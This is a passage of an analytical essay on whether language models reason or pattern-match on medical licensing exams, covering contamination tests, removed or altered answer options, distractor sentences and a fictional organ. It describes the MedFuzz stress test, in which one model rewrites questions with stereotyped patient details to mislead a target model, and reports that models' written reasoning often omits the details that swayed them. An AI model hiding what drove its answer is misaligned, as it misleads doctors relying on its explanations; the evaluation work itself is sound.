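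GPT-4 was not among the 14 models, but Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an earlier test that included it. Deng and colleagues hid one wrong option in questions from MMLU and asked the model to supply it. GPT-4 gave the exact wording 57% of the time. Some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the missing number in a series, but 57% seems high for guesswork. OpenAI had searched a sample of MMLU questions and found contamination in only about 0.6%, so one of the two methods must be misleading. Until someone explains the discrepancy, GPT-4's scores on the medical subjects in MMLU, which reached 95%, deserve more suspicion than its scores on the official practice questions.

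### How much exposure could explain

Suppose GPT-4 had memorised a share *c* of the official questions and always answered those correctly, and that it answered a share *a* of the others correctly. Its score would be

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

If GPT-4 could answer only 60% of unfamiliar questions, a borderline pass, it would have needed to memorise about three-fifths of the questions (*c* = 0.6) to reach the 84% that Nori and colleagues reported. MELD detected no memorisation on that scale, and GPT-4 scored 85% on German exams written after nearly all of its training data had been collected. Exposure to the questions therefore cannot be the main reason for its score.

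Exposure could still account for a few points without any of these tests detecting it. The evidence is good for exams held after 2021, fairly good for the official practice questions, and poor for MMLU.

The tests on new exams make it unlikely that GPT-4's scores came from memorised questions. Memorised facts and pattern matching are still as plausible as before, so none of this evidence shows that GPT-4 reasoned its way to the answers.

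OpenAI could settle most of the remaining uncertainty by searching GPT-4's training data for the official questions. The search would need to cover both questions and answers, and look for paraphrases and translations instead of exact strings. For future models, Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend that benchmark makers keep some questions private, release new ones on a fixed schedule, and report separate scores for questions published after a model's training cutoff. The makers of the USMLE are well placed to do this because they could match old and new questions by how difficult human candidates find them.

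A controlled experiment would directly measure how much exposure to exam questions can help a model. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same data, except that one copy's data would also include a set of exam questions, and compare the scores. The cost would probably limit them to models much smaller than GPT-4, so they still wouldn't learn how much exposure helped GPT-4.

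## What happens when the answer options are removed or changed

Even if GPT-4 had never seen a question before, the right answer was among the options it was given. Doctors get no such list from their patients. GPT-4 took the MedQA test once with five options per question and once with four, so comparing the two scores gives a first idea of how much the options helped.

### Correcting for guesses

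The traditional correction for guessing assumes that a candidate either knows the answer or picks an option blindly. If the candidate knows a share *k* of the answers and each question has *m* options, the expected score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*,

which gives

*k* = (*s* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*).

GPT-4 scored 74.71% with five options. The formula gives (0.7471 − 0.2)/0.8, or 68.4% known. With four options, the same knowledge should produce a score of 68.4% plus a quarter of the remaining 31.6%, or 76.3%. GPT-4 actually scored 78.87%.

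The extra 2.6 points are a large gain for the few questions they come from. GPT-4 missed 322 of the 1,273 questions when it had five options. The four-option version removes one wrong option. If that option was chosen at random, it was the one GPT-4 had picked in about 80 of the 322 cases, and GPT-4 then had to choose again. Random guessing would get about 20 of those 80 right. GPT-4's score rose by 53 questions, so its second choice was apparently right about two-thirds of the time. The same calculation gives 45% for GPT-3.5. Both figures are rough, since some answers may have changed for other reasons.

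When GPT-4 was wrong, its second choice was often right. This is partial knowledge, like that of a doctor who has narrowed a diagnosis to two diseases. But partial knowledge raises exam scores considerably, because the options always include the right answer.

### Taking the options away

The most direct test is to delete the options and have the model write its own answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with 2,576 of the questions in a 2026 study, and the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The drops ranged from about 24 to 40 percentage points.

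By the formula above, a score of 82.3% with four options corresponds to 76.4% without lucky guesses, so guessing accounts for only about 6 of the 31 points. Partial knowledge must account for some of the other 25, and the rest may have causes unrelated to the models.

Some questions have no definite answer without their options. For example, "Which of the following foods contains the most vitamin C?" can't be answered without the list of foods. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept such questions in, and one of their results suggests that this mattered. With the options shown, the models did 7.4 points better on questions they could rebuild from the options than on the others. Without the options, the advantage was 14.5 points. Vague questions would widen the gap because they are hard to rebuild from the options and hard to answer without them, but memorised questions could also widen it.

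Other questions have several good answers, but the official key lists only one. In Nori and colleagues' example of a woman with high blood calcium, the official answer is that parathyroid hormone increases the production of active vitamin D. A model that had not seen the options might correctly write that the hormone releases calcium from bone, and a grader who compared this with the key would probably mark it wrong. In the 2026 study, a language model graded the answers, and an independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 sampled verdicts. This suggests that the grader could match answers to the key, but it is weaker evidence that the key held the only acceptable answers.

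Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tried to address both problems. They automatically filtered exam questions for ones that make sense without options, then had medical experts check a sample of the models' answers. After the filtering, the experts still rejected the question itself in 167 of 1,200 cases. On the 743 usable samples, the experts accepted 220 answers, while the language model used as a grader accepted 270. Agreement between the experts and the grader, corrected for chance in the same way as the exam scores above, was 0.649 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

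A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found several kinds of mistakes. Some answers fitted a valid reading of the question that the key did not cover. Others contained an error in an unnecessary detail, or nonexistent medical terms. The automatic grader was on balance too lenient, so strict grading is not an obvious explanation for the low scores on open questions. However, these were mostly Polish answers from fairly small models, and clumsy Polish caused part of the disagreement.

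Several models appear in both studies, including the two MedGemma models. MedGemma 27B lost 37.6 points in the 2026 study by Nananukul and Kejriwal. It lost about 17 points on the Polish exams, averaging 60.0% with options and 43.3% on the filtered questions without them. The smaller MedGemma 4B lost 40.0 points in the 2026 study and 20 on the Polish exams. The comparison is loose, because the filtered questions are only part of the Polish exams and the models started from much lower scores there, which left them less to lose. Still, badly suited questions probably account for a good share of the 31 points.

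### Do people lose as much?

People also find open questions harder, so the useful measure is how much more the models' scores drop. In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions that each have an open and a multiple-choice version. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored an average of 39.43 points lower on the open versions, compared with a drop of 22.29 points for people.

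People's scores also fell, by more than half as much as the models' did. People presumably did not learn medicine by predicting text, so a drop in scores is not enough to show that the models' knowledge is fake. The other 17 points of the models' drop are better evidence that they depend on answer options more than people do, though the size of a drop also depends on each group's starting score.

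Part of the excess comes from training. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* reports that HuatuoGPT-o1 and AlphaMed, medical models trained specifically on multiple-choice questions, do worse on open ones. A third model, m1, was also trained on multiple-choice questions but shows no such drop. On *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, some small reasoning models that had learned from DeepSeek's output responded to open questions by inventing answer options in their chain of thought. They then often returned just the letter of one of these options, which is useless to a reader who hasn't seen the list, so a model may get no marks even if it knows the medicine.

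According to Griot and colleagues, doctors did better than GPT-4 in a Swedish study that used complex cases from the specialist exam in family medicine, where candidates answer in free text. GPT-4 had outscored third-year residents by 16 points on American multiple-choice questions in the same specialty. The two exams differ in too many ways to attribute the reversal to the missing answer options alone, but it is consistent with the other studies.

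### Hiding the question instead

The opposite experiment keeps the options and hides the question. A model that relied only on the case would then score no better than chance. Singh and colleagues masked more and more of each question until nothing was left. With the whole question masked, the three models still averaged 6.7 points above chance on the multiple-choice version, and GPT-4o scored 37.34%, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four options. All three scored close to zero on the open questions, as expected.

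Earlier work had found the same outside medicine. Lasik and colleagues cite experiments by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in which models shown only the answer options beat the baseline in 11 of 12 tests, by as much as 33 points. Memorisation did not fully explain the results. The models seemed to use relations among the options, and sometimes inferred the question from them.

An options-only score shows that clues exist. It does not show that a model relies on them when it can also read the case, any more than a student's ability to guess from the options proves that the student skipped the question. But it does suggest a stricter correction for guessing. Suppose that GPT-4, whenever it did not know an answer, did as well as GPT-4o did with the question hidden. Its 78.87% on four-option MedQA would then correspond to

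(0.7887 − 0.3734) / (1 − 0.3734) = 66.3%

known, compared with 71.8% if it guessed blindly. The stricter figure is probably too low, because questions that are easy to guess from their options tend to be easy in general, and GPT-4 would have known many of them anyway. Clues in the options alone are therefore worth perhaps five points of GPT-4's score. Elimination with the help of the case is a separate matter, and the open-question results suggest that it is worth more.

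### "None of the other answers"

A third kind of test keeps the multiple-choice format but replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), who used this test in *None of the Others*, argue that a model can no longer succeed by linking the question to a familiar answer and has to rule out every other option.

Bedi and colleagues applied this to medicine. They altered 100 MedQA questions to make "None of the other answers" the right choice, and a clinician accepted 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions with a zero-shot prompt that asked for written reasoning. The figures here come from the paper's table because its text attributes some of the drops in accuracy to the wrong models.

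| Model | Original questions (%) | Altered questions (%) | Right answers lost (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 26 |

The sample is small, but most of these drops are too large to be chance. GPT-4o's marks could have changed on at most 45 questions, and even then McNemar's test gives a *z* of 3.7. DeepSeek-R1's loss of six questions is less certain, since it passes the test only if no more than eight marks changed in all. (The paper's own confidence intervals are of little use, because they correspond to fractions of 74 questions instead of 68.)

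Bedi and colleagues assume that the original and altered questions call for the same clinical reasoning, which is doubtful. Licensing questions usually ask for the *best* answer or the *most appropriate* next step. Once the best answer is removed, the second best may be quite defensible, which is presumably why the clinician accepted only 68 of the 100 altered questions. A doctor who is sure of the diagnosis may still be unsure whether one of the remaining options is acceptable.

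A more serious objection is that the new option introduces its own bias. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is common in exams and usually wrong. On MMLU, GPT-3.5's score fell from 66% to 9% with this option. Blind guessing would have scored about 25%, so GPT-3.5 must have been avoiding the option regardless of the question's subject.

The bias can also go the other way. Lasik and colleagues ran a similar test on the Polish exams, along with several other changes, and 20 of their 21 models scored lower. The exception, a small medical model called MediPhi, scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. The researchers found that this gain came from overfitting to the option "None of the answers is correct", not from being better at medicine.

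The results for GPT-4 Turbo, a later model in the GPT-4 family, do not fit the extreme version of this objection. Its MMLU score fell from 81% to 51%, but 51% is still well above what guessing would give, so the model often recognised that no other option was right. Its score on Spanish university-entrance questions, translated into English, fell from 84% to 58%. Those questions had never been published, so memorising them can't explain either score.

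Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, removed one source of doubt by using only questions that all their large models had already answered correctly. When they replaced the right option with "None of the above", every model got a substantial number wrong. When they left "None of the above" off the list and mentioned only in the instructions that possibly none of the options applied, most models were right less than 40% of the time. This is a practical defect, whether or not one calls it a failure of reasoning, because a clinical tool that picks from a list will sometimes get a list without the right treatment.

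We don't know how people would do on these altered questions. Bedi and colleagues had no human participants. Wen and colleagues expect that people would mostly do well but did not test this, and they concede that people have also learned strategies for "none of the above". A medical student who has sat dozens of exams, for example, could have learned that the option is usually wrong.

The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least in Bedi and colleagues' test. In the Spanish team's test on the English MMLU questions, o3-mini and a relative of DeepSeek-R1 also lost the smallest share of their scores. This is hard to explain if the test measured only a tendency to avoid one phrase. A model that checks the options one by one before it answers has an advantage here. GPT-4 could not do that in writing in March 2023 because it had to answer with a single token.

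### An exam on an organ that does not exist

All of these tests keep the medical facts, but Griot and colleagues' exam removed them by asking about the Glianorex, the invented organ. The table groups the English questions by the model that wrote them, and the last column gives the average score across both groups, weighted by the number of questions in each.

| Test-taker | GPT-4 Turbo's questions (%) | Claude's questions (%) | All (%) |
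|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 72 | 73 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65 | 69 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 60 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 59 | 54 | 57 |
| Two physicians (100 questions) | – | – | 27 each |

One of the questions shows how a model can score 70% on a test about the fictional Glianorex. A man who works night shifts, eats badly and drinks is in hospital after severe mood swings and tremors. "Emotional Intensity Disease" runs in his family, and the task is to choose his tests and treatment. One option combines a blood test with a supplement, exercise, no alcohol, a better sleep schedule and help with stress. Two of the others propose surgery or a transplant. A reader who knows nothing about the Glianorex can see that the combined plan addresses the problems in the description one by one. Choosing it for that reason is probably both a test-taking trick and ordinary medical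 sense, though it is hard to tell the two apart here.

Griot and colleagues tested another model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% on the options alone. Chance accounts for 25 points of the full score, clues in the options for about 21, and the fit between the description and the options for the other 24. Asking the model to write out its reasoning barely changed the score (70.3%). Its choices were not significantly longer or shorter than the alternatives, so it was not simply picking the longest option.

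The 46.5% is higher than the 37.34% that GPT-4o scored on real medical questions with the question text hidden. The models differ, but the gap is more likely due to the Glianorex options, which were written by language models and contain more clues than those written by human examiners. GPT-4 Turbo, at least, had no advantage on its own questions, since it scored slightly lower on them than on Claude's.

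The physicians' 27% is weaker evidence than it looks. There were only two physicians, and they reported guessing because many of the questions asked for made-up facts. They may not have searched the wording for clues as a determined candidate would. Someone who had prepared for a multiple-choice exam without reading the textbook might score higher.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 67% on the Glianorex questions and GPT-3.5 scored 65%, a difference well within the margin of error. On the official practice questions, the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 27 to 35 points. If exam technique had produced that lead, GPT-4 Turbo should also have been far ahead on the Glianorex questions, where models had little else to rely on. The comparison isn't exact, because the Glianorex test used later versions of the models. But it suggests that GPT-4's advantage on the real exam came from its stored medical facts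 or its ability to use them, and that GPT-3.5 already had the exam technique.

### A fair test

Each of these experiments takes one kind of help away from the model and changes something else at the same time.

| Change | What the model can no longer use | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the options | Recognition, elimination and lucky guesses | Some questions lose their definite answer, and someone has to judge the replies |
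| Hide the question | The case | The task becomes a guessing game that no exam contains |
| Replace the right option with "None of the other answers" | Recognition of the right answer | The examinee must reject every other option and pick one that is usually wrong |
| Invent the organ | Medical facts about it | Language models write the questions, and general medical principles still apply |

Researchers need human controls to interpret a change in GPT-4's score when the answer options are removed. They could start with new, unpublished questions that several clinicians agree can be answered without options. For each question, a panel would list all acceptable answers in advance, and graders would not know whether a reply came from a person or a model.

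The "none" option needs its own control. It should appear in every question and be correct in a known share of them, so that always avoiding it or always choosing it doesn't help. In some questions, it should replace a wrong option while the right answer stays on the list. If scores also fell on those questions, the phrase itself would be contributing to the drop.

A model can answer every version of a question in separate prompts, but people would remember the first version, so each person should see only one, assigned at random. The human group should also include candidates who score about as well as the model on the ordinary questions, because someone who scores 60% on those can't drop as far as someone who scores 90%.

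The quantity to report is then the model's extra loss,

(*M*₁ − *M*₂) − (*H*₁ − *H*₂),

where *M* and *H* are the model's and the people's scores, before the change (1) and after it (2). For the open questions in FreeMedQA, this comes to 39.4 − 22.3, or about 17 points. For "None of the other answers", half of the formula is still missing.

The test would also need many more than 68 questions. If a model's marks change on about 30% of the questions, measuring its drop in score to within five percentage points would take about 460 questions, and more after accounting for the uncertainty in the human scores.

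## Does the answer change when the case changes?

Researchers can also change the facts about the patient instead of the answer options, which is closer to what happens when a doctor learns something new. A model that works through a case should respond to relevant details and ignore irrelevant ones.

Take an invented question:

> A 30-year-old man has had a sore throat and a fever for two days. A throat swab confirms a streptococcal infection. Which drug should he take? (A) Amoxicillin (B) Azithromycin (C) Aciclovir (D) Fluconazole

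The answer is amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. Now add one of these sentences:

- "His neighbour once had a severe allergic reaction to penicillin." The answer is still amoxicillin.
- "He once had a severe allergic reaction to penicillin." Amoxicillin is now dangerous, and the answer becomes azithromycin.

The two sentences share almost all their words but differ in who had the allergic reaction. A model that answers azithromycin whenever it sees "allergic reaction to penicillin" gets the patient's version right and the neighbour's wrong. A model that answers amoxicillin whenever it sees "streptococcal" gets only the neighbour's version right. To get both right, a model has to connect the allergy to the right person.

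If GPT-4 changed its answer when a penicillin allergy was added to the case, that would be only modest evidence of reasoning, because students learn by rote to avoid penicillin in allergic patients. Adding a less familiar detail would be a better test of reasoning.

Most published tests make only one kind of change to a case. This limits what they can show, because a model that ignored every added sentence would look perfect on a test that only adds irrelevant details.

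### Details that should not matter

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on MedQA questions with an irrelevant sentence added. GPT-4o wrote each sentence around a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong answer. Some sentences use the term in a non-medical sense, for example by saying that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. Others attach a medical detail to a bystander, such as a relative or a pet.

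In one case, a man lies drowsy outside his apartment. His speech is slurred and he smells of alcohol, but his blood alcohol is only 0.04%. The added sentence says that his aunt's friend carries candy for her low blood sugar. GPT-4o treated the candy as evidence about the man and diagnosed low blood sugar.

The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Models | Term in a non-medical sense | Detail about a bystander |
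|---|---|---|
| Proprietary (8) | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Open, medical (3) | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Open, general (18) | 10.9 | 10.6 |

Individual models lost between 1.3 and 17.9 points. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. The original GPT-4 was a proprietary model. If it had lost about four points, its 84% on the official practice questions would still have been far above the pass mark.

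Another case suggests one source of the loss. A boy has painful urination and red urine, and the question asks about the structure of the virus responsible. The added sentence compares the plot of a mystery novel to single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a hint and chose the option with single-stranded DNA, though it also wrote that the virus it proposed doesn't usually infect the urinary tract. This is poor medical reasoning but a familiar exam technique. A student might also have wondered about the novel, because exam writers rarely include a sentence for no reason.

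Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that models lack clinicians' ability to filter out irrelevant information. Clinicians were not given the altered questions, so the experiment supports only the part of that comparison about models. The weakness it shows could matter in practice, because software that drafts notes from recorded consultations will pick up a lot of irrelevant talk about other people.

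The order of the facts can also matter. Vishwanath and colleagues cite a study of real patient cases in which presenting the same information in a different order changed diagnostic accuracy by up to 18%.

A randomly chosen sentence may promote an answer that the model was never likely to choose. For all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set, *EXCISE* (2026) instead selects which wrong option to promote, and then how to word the sentence. In the two models compared, selecting the option lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.1 points more than a random sentence did, and selecting the wording lowered it by a further 3.5 to 6.1 points.

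The added sentences seem to pull models towards particular options, as the pattern-matching view would predict, because the harm depended on which wrong answer a sentence promoted. Extra length alone wouldn't explain that. Two doctoral students in a geriatric epidemiology laboratory independently checked 100 of the altered questions, and neither found one in which the added sentence changed the right answer or gave a clinician usable evidence. Practising clinicians would have been better judges of whether the evidence was usable.

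### An attacker that learns from failure

*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) is the harshest distraction test on a version of GPT-4. The team, which again included Eric Horvitz, tested GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 on 1,181 MedQA questions, so the results don't directly describe the March 2023 model.

One copy of GPT-4 Turbo, the attacker, edits a question to make another model, the target, change its right answer to a wrong one. The attacker is given the right answer and adds details about the patient, such as income, origin or habits, under instructions to keep the right answer obvious to a knowledgeable clinician. The target writes out its reasoning, rates its confidence in each option and chooses one. If the target is still right, the attacker receives all of this output, analyses why the attempt failed and tries again, up to five times. The target receives each version as a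 new question, with no record of the earlier attempts.

The patient details are meant to mislead only someone who reasons from stereotypes. The NBME tells its question writers not to use patient characteristics this way, so we can't tell from an ordinary exam score whether such details would mislead a model.

In the main published example, a six-year-old boy has jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain, and his blood contains elongated, curved cells. The correct answer is sickle cell disease. The attacker added that the boy's parents were immigrants from a region where haemoglobin C, another inherited variant, is more common. It also added frequent hospital visits, herbal treatments and a family history of thalassaemia, a different inherited anaemia. The target, in this case GPT-3.5, changed its answer to haemoglobin C.

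This mistake is less clear-cut than the one about the candy. A parent's region of origin does affect the chance of an inherited blood disorder, and Ness and colleagues acknowledge that the added history favours the wrong options. The question also refers to a picture of a laboratory test that separates the types of haemoglobin, but the model had only the text. A careful doctor should still have kept to the diagnosis of sickle cell disease because of the curved cells, perhaps with a little less confidence.

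GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost accuracy under attack, but after five attempts to mislead them, both still did about as well as the average human on the USMLE, whose score Ness and colleagues put at 76.6%. The human figure comes from ordinary exams, in which no one was trying to mislead the students.

The procedure also exaggerates the damage. It stops at the first wrong answer, and the models ran on a setting that allows their answers to vary. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering a certain question correctly, whatever anyone adds to it. The chance that it survives five attempts is

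0.95⁵ = 0.77,

so 23% of attacks on such questions would succeed even though the additions had no effect. Ness and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times and averaged the results, which makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this bias.

For individual cases they have a better safeguard. The attacker writes 30 control versions with the same sentence structure but harmless content. Instead of immigrants from a region with more haemoglobin C, for instance, the boy's parents become researchers in a region with more malaria. Let *p*₀ be the model's probability of choosing the right answer to the original question, *p*ₐ the probability after the attack and *p*ᵢ the probability with control *i*. The test counts how often

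|*p*ᵢ − *p*₀| ≥ |*p*ₐ − *p*₀|,

that is, how often a harmless change moves the model at least as much as the attack did. For the boy with sickle cell disease this happened in fewer than one control in 30. In the other cases reported, the proportion ranged from 10% to 63%, so those successes could easily have been chance.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably show what had changed the answer. In most successful attacks on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, it left out at least one of the added details, which is a minor fault because that detail may have had no influence. In roughly 10% to 20%, it mentioned none of them, which is more serious because a doctor reading the explanation would see no sign of the stereotype that may have produced the answer.

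GPT-4 Turbo withstood most of this pressure, so its answers to ordinary exam cases evidently did not just follow the last cue. But it could write out its reasoning, which GPT-4 could not do in the one-letter test, and that may have made it harder to distract.

### When the usual answer is wrong

In the opposite kind of test, one detail makes the familiar answer wrong, as with the patient who has the penicillin allergy. Jonathan Kim and colleagues wrote 100 such USMLE-style questions, called mARC-QA, for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*.

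The idea goes back to 1942, when the psychologist Abraham Luchins described how people who had solved several puzzles by one roundabout method kept using it on puzzles with a much simpler solution. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

Kim and colleagues try in three ways to make a model give a familiar answer that doesn't fit the case. Some questions pair a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual answer. Others seem to call for an immediate diagnosis or treatment when the sensible choice is to gather more information, which is an option in 53 of the 100 questions. A third group gives a test result near the usual treatment threshold, along with a reason that threshold doesn't apply to the patient.

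One question describes a patient who has no brain and takes a blood-thinning drug, which would normally make a brain bleed a concern. GPT-4o's answer was still suspected bleeding inside the skull, and it cited an abnormal recording of brain activity in support. The better choice was to ask for more history, since the patient's lethargy might have been long-standing. In another question, about measuring blood pressure in a patient with an amputated limb, o1 recommended a special forehead cuff that does not exist.

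Five physicians averaged 66%, with a standard error of 5.3 points. Three were specialists in internal medicine, one in paediatrics and one in neurology. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Most of the others scored below 50%, and a few did no better than guessing. The physicians' lead over every model was statistically significant.

Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain scores this low. The set includes only questions that at least two of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer, and DeepSeek-R1 scores above 90% on ordinary MedQA questions. The physicians' score of 66%, by contrast, is close to what Kim and colleagues consider typical for board exams.

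The prompt may have lowered the models' scores. It included solved examples from MMLU, where the familiar answer is usually right, so it could have strengthened the habit of choosing the familiar answer, which the questions were meant to expose. A zero-shot run would test this. Many of the questions also reward refusing to commit to an answer, which licensing exams seldom do, so a model could fail them because it has learned that exams expect a definite answer.

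Kim and colleagues concede that clinicians are unlikely to meet these patients. They wrote the questions to find where models fail, rather than to estimate how often models would fail in clinical practice. The result is still the strongest evidence in this group for the pattern-matching view, because the models often gave the habitual answer even though they had the relevant medical knowledge and the question stated the decisive fact.

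### Whether physicians make the same errors

Physicians got a third of the mARC-QA questions wrong, but it is less clear whether they fell into the same traps.

At least three of the five physicians missed each of 20 questions in the set of 100. The table compares the physicians' accuracy on those 20 with DeepSeek-R1's. Subtracting the model's correct answers on those 20 from its total gives its score on the other 80.

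| | 20 questions most physicians missed (%) | Other 80 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 36 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51 | 52 |

DeepSeek-R1 did equally well on both groups of questions, but this doesn't establish that people and the model find different questions hard, because the 20 questions most physicians missed may be no harder than the rest. If every question were equally difficult and each physician had a 66% chance of getting it right, at least three of the five would miss about 22 questions by luck, and the physicians' accuracy on those would be about 35%. The real figures, 20 questions and 36%, are close to that. Five physicians are too few to show which questions are hard for people, let alone whether the same ones are hard for models.

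DeepSeek-R1's errors were systematic. Kim and colleagues asked it each of the 20 questions 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days to vary the wording slightly. It was consistently right on nine questions, consistently wrong on eight and undecided on three. A physician asked the same questions 15 times might be just as consistent.

The researchers read the model's explanations for the nine it got right and found that it had followed the constraints in the question where most of the physicians had not. The model could therefore perform the kind of step it missed elsewhere.

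Research on doctors' mistakes is further evidence that these failures are not peculiar to machines. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) cites work that finds cognitive errors in most misdiagnoses. A common one is anchoring, in which a doctor settles on an early impression and gives too little weight to later information. The study also found anchoring in DeepSeek-R1, which answered 93 of 100 MedQA cases correctly. One of its seven errors involved a newborn who was vomiting bile. The model fixed on the classic picture of a blocked duodenum, although the late onset and a normal prenatal ultrasound were reasons to reconsider.

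The distraction tests have no human results for comparison. People checked the altered questions or picked out examples, but none of them took the exam. It seems unlikely that a doctor would diagnose a man based on a detail about his aunt's friend's candy, but it is much easier to imagine a tired doctor being misled by a stereotype about immigrant families.

### What reasoning models have improved

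Plain distraction has become less of a problem. In Vishwanath and colleagues' test, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both capable of extended reasoning, were among the most robust models. Reasoning may not fully explain this, because models with higher scores on the original questions generally lost less accuracy. In small models built on Llama 3, reasoning distillation (training on a stronger model's output) lowered accuracy and made the models easier to distract with details about bystanders.

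Training models to reason has helped less with questions that tempt them into habitual answers. DeepSeek built R1 by training its V3 model family to reason, yet R1 beat V3 by only two points on mARC-QA, and o1 scored slightly lower than both. The prompt asked every model to write out its reasoning, which may have narrowed the gap. Reasoning models had a clearer advantage when the correct choice was "None of the other answers", perhaps because checking each option in turn helps when the right one is missing, but helps less when the model has already misread the patient's case.

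*MedEinst* (2026) suggests how longer reasoning can go wrong. It tests models on diagnoses in which key evidence contradicts the usual answer, and it sorts the failures of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into three kinds:

- The model never mentions the key evidence.
- The model mentions the evidence but chooses the most likely diagnosis without trying to rule it out.
- The model invents a mechanism that makes the contradictory evidence fit the wrong diagnosis.

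The researchers associate the last kind with more advanced models such as GPT-5. A model that is better at constructing arguments can also make a better case for a wrong answer. Moëll and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tended to be longer when its answer was wrong, which is consistent with this, though hard questions could also explain the extra length.

Newer models remain sensitive to wrong answer options too: in *CLEAR* (2026), each additional one lowered accuracy, even for GPT-5.2.

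These results don't show the limits of current models. The models in Kim and colleagues' study date from early 2025 at the latest, and models have improved a great deal since. Measuring how much of the 14-point gap between the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 remains would require rerunning the 100 questions on models from late 2026. But the questions have been public for some time, so a high score now may partly reflect contamination. MCML (2026), a machine-learning centre in Munich, reports on a *Nature Health* study that uses continually changing tests, which can expose weaknesses that static benchmarks miss.

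### Scoring both changes together

A better test would use both versions of each case, such as the one where the neighbour has the allergy and the one where the patient does, and give credit only when the model gets both right. A model that always ignores the added sentence gets every neighbour question right and every patient question wrong, while a model that always follows it does the reverse. Both would average 50% if the questions were scored separately, but 0% if they were scored in pairs.

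If models matched physicians on complete pairs, that would support the reasoning view, especially if the decisive detail was one that textbooks rarely mention. GPT-4 rewrote the schistosomiasis case sensibly, which suggests it might have done well, but nobody scored it on a test like this.

The pattern-matching view predicts that models will handle the penicillin allergy, which appears in many texts, and do much worse with the patient who has no brain, even though the logic is no harder. If accuracy depended on the number of steps a case required and not on how familiar the detail was, that would count against this view. Physicians would need to take the same test, because a similar drop among them would mean that unfamiliar cases are hard in themselves.

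Neither result would show whether the validity view is right, because a model that got every pair right might still fail with a patient who forgets to mention the allergy.

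## Looking up a fact or working through a case

To rule out amoxicillin for a man with a penicillin allergy, a model must recall that amoxicillin is a penicillin and infer that he can't take it. Most licensing questions require both recall and reasoning. Whether GPT-4 used one fact to infer the next is still disputed.

### A question with two steps

*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes the case of a 45-year-old mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He doesn't smoke and has never had asthma. He is pale and sweating, his pupils are small, and he has wheezing throughout his lungs. The test-taker has to identify the best treatment, which is atropine with pralidoxime. The question could instead have been how atropine helps him.

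1. *From findings to diagnosis.* Small pupils, sweating and wheezing together suggest too much acetylcholine, a chemical that nerves use to signal to muscles and glands. Organophosphate pesticides block the enzyme that breaks acetylcholine down, and a man working on farm machinery may well have touched one.
2. *From diagnosis to drug mechanism.* Atropine treats organophosphate poisoning by blocking receptors that acetylcholine acts on.

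Both steps use stored facts. The inference consists in taking the result of the first step as the starting point of the second. In the notation of *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of such chains, the answer is

*r*₂(*r*₁(*x*)),

where *x* stands for the findings, *r*₁ leads from findings to diagnosis and *r*₂ from diagnosis to mechanism. The diagnosis, *r*₁(*x*), is the "bridge entity", and neither the question nor the options need to mention it.

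A model could also learn a direct link from *x* to the answer, because farm work, small pupils and atropine often appear together in exam preparation material. It would then choose the right option without representing the poisoning. According to *Layer-Order Inversion*, it remains unclear whether language models split such questions into steps or store the combined link.

When InstructGPT answered correctly, its written reasoning usually showed both correct recall and correct reasoning. An expert marked 50 of its written answers for Liévin and colleagues, and 16 of them reached the right answer. Of those 16, 15 contained a correct reasoning step and 14 contained correctly recalled knowledge.

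### Sorting questions by what they demand

Jin and colleagues divided the MedQA questions into two types. The first asks for a single piece of knowledge, such as a symptom of schizophrenia, and typically takes one step. The second describes a patient and typically takes several. In one example, a 57-year-old man has a wasted forearm with weak reflexes and a stiff leg on the same side. The question doesn't name his disease, so the examinee has to recognise ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, and then choose a mutation in the gene SOD1, which causes some inherited cases.

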